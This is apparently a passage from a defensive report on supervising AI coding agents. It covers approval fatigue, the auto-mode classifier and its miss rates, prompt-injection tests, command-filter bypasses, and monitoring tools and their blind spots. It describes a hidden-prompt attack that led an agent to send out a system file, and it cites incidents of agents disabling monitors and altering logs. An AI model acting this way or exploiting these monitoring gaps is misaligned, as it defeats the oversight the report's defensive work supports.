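Many agents ask the user for approval before running a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Neither figure measures how many users read the requests, since a careful user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless.

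An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. During a coding task, the organisers replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers working on real projects may be more careful. Even if those developers were three times as likely to reject such commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

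In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the model run some commands without asking for approval. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter, such as Python, which in effect approves any program the model writes in that language. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several plans in August, replaces most permission requests with a language model that classifies each action as allowed or blocked. Auto mode ignores rules that approve a whole interpreter. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, so an instruction hidden in a web page cannot reach it directly. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reviews those actions.

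In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so adding a human who clicks through requests would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%).

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger:

| Test | Dangerous actions that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% |
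| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety firm, after Anthropic made improvements | 7% |

The first row comes from an early version and a small sample, but it shows the hardest problem. Anthropic found that the classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. If someone says "clean up my branches", the classifier has to decide whether that includes deleting copies that colleagues use.

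In a further test, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is only limited evidence that the classifier works, because the models resisted almost every attack even without permission checks, when 0.09% of attempts succeeded.

Anthropic paid for or carried out these tests and has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruptions, so independent replications would be useful. Still, the main finding about people is plausible. Approval requests are a poor defence when they appear dozens of times a day, but they may work much better if they are rare and concern something the user understands.

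Command filters, which compare a command with a list of forbidden patterns, are weaker still. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Adversa AI, a security company, could bypass the filters in 10 of the 11 agents it tested. A filter can still catch a mistake, such as a command that would delete the wrong folder, but developers shouldn't rely on one to contain an attacker.

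### Linking a program to the model's request

Monitoring records what programs actually do. Suppose a firm has an agent that writes reports, and its inventory lists two tools, `search_documents` and `write_summary`. Neither name suggests an interpreter. A monitor on the agent's computer might record the following:

| Time | Event | Link to the model's request |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14.10 | The model requests `write_summary` for `june.csv` | This is the request |
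| 10:02:14.22 | The agent, process 410, starts Python as process 522 | Process 410 started it, 0.12 seconds after the request |
| 10:02:14.31 | Process 522 opens `june.csv` | The file name matches |
| 10:02:14.90 | Process 522 connects to an unfamiliar address | The same process opened the file |

The log shows that `write_summary` starts Python, which was not declared in the settings, but this doesn't prove that the model writes the program. The tool is a fixed function if Python runs the same script every time, and an interpreter if the program text changes with each request and matches text in the model's output. A tester can check by running a hash probe while the monitor is on and looking for the process that handled it.

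*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automatically matches messages between an agent and its model with events from the Linux kernel. The tool checks which process started which, whether an event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and whether a file name, address or command appears in both. A second language model then reviews the combined record for actions that don't fit the task.

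In one test, a software project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. The monitoring tool AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model identified the attack. This single demonstration doesn't establish an error rate. AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average across three tasks, and by 4.9% at most. It reads everything that passes between the agent and the model, so its logs may contain confidential data and need protection.

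Timing and process numbers are less useful if an agent writes a script now and another program runs it at night. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore marks files as well as processes. It marks any process that the agent starts, any file that a marked process writes, and any process that later reads a marked file, so the script's actions can still be traced to the agent. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain of events that the application's own log had missed, and it slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. The marks show only a possible connection to the agent, and on a busy machine they could spread to many ordinary programs.

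According to Shteinberg, firms that use Microsoft Defender can make similar links by searching its records of local agents together with its logs of processes, files, network connections and accounts.

### What monitoring misses

Some interpreters never start a new process. The quote assistant's `calculate` tool evaluates formulas inside the web server, so a list of new processes would show nothing unusual. Monitoring might detect malicious code only when the server opened a file or contacted an address that it normally doesn't use.

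Short-lived sandboxes are hard to monitor because a program can finish in milliseconds, between a monitoring tool's checks, and deleting the sandbox may delete its logs. A microVM also hides its programs from a monitor on the host, because their system calls go to a separate kernel. Firms that adopt stronger isolation therefore need to send logs out of the sandbox as it runs, or record the files and network connections that cross its boundary.

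Remote tools may leave almost no local trace. If a firm's application uses Anthropic's hosted code execution tool, the firm's computer records a connection to Anthropic but no Python process. To detect the tool, the firm has to check its requests to the model or the provider's records.

Monitoring may be hardest on developers' machines, where programmers and coding agents both install packages, start compilers and download files. Local agents run with their user's permissions, so a log may attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Zheng and colleagues point out that, in a system log, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. An alert for every new Python process would be useless on these machines but could be very informative on a server that should only answer customers' questions.

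An agent might also interfere with the monitor. Abdollahi and colleagues cite reviews of recent incidents in which agents disabled monitoring and altered logs. Their system, Airlock, keeps the access rules, credentials and logs in a second virtual machine, and the agent's files and network traffic pass through it. An attacker who takes over the agent's entire virtual machine can't change the rules or erase the logs. On a test board, Airlock reduced file performance and increased the delay for small network messages by less than 15% each, but it cut network bandwidth by half or more. It is a research prototype for one family of Arm processors, so most firms can't use it yet. They can apply the same principle by sending logs to a separate machine where the agent has no account.

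### What official bodies and developers recommend

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice on agents, as CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains these recommendations, among many others:

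- Use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access.
- Isolate agents in environments from which they cannot write to logs.
- Replace permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is finished.
- Require human approval where an error would be costly, for example before system resets, outbound network connections or the deletion of critical records. The designer or operator should decide which actions need approval, not the agent.
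- Monitor what agents do internally as well as their inputs and outputs, and check their reports against independent records.

In further advice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

Most of this is sensible, but approval for outbound connections would be hard to apply literally. A coding agent can make dozens of connections while it installs software, and by the fiftieth request few users would notice a dangerous one. It would be better for someone to approve a short list of addresses once and have the sandbox block the rest. The agencies also recommend comprehensive logs but acknowledge that agents' logs are often huge and repetitive. A firm with limited staff could start with new processes, outbound connections and uses of credentials, the events most relevant to running code.

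The joint guidance recommends isolation but does not specify a type of sandbox. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, was more specific in earlier advice that Marchand and colleagues cite. It considers a virtual machine the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges.

Unlike the agencies, Anthropic now prefers a classifier to human approval for routine commands. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To do one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

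Anthropic's arrangement seems reasonable for code that affects only a disposable copy of a project, and the sandbox limits the damage if the classifier is wrong. The agencies' advice is better suited to an agent that holds credentials for valuable systems. By their standard, a firm should not give the quote assistant any access to the customer database, even if its code runs in a microVM.
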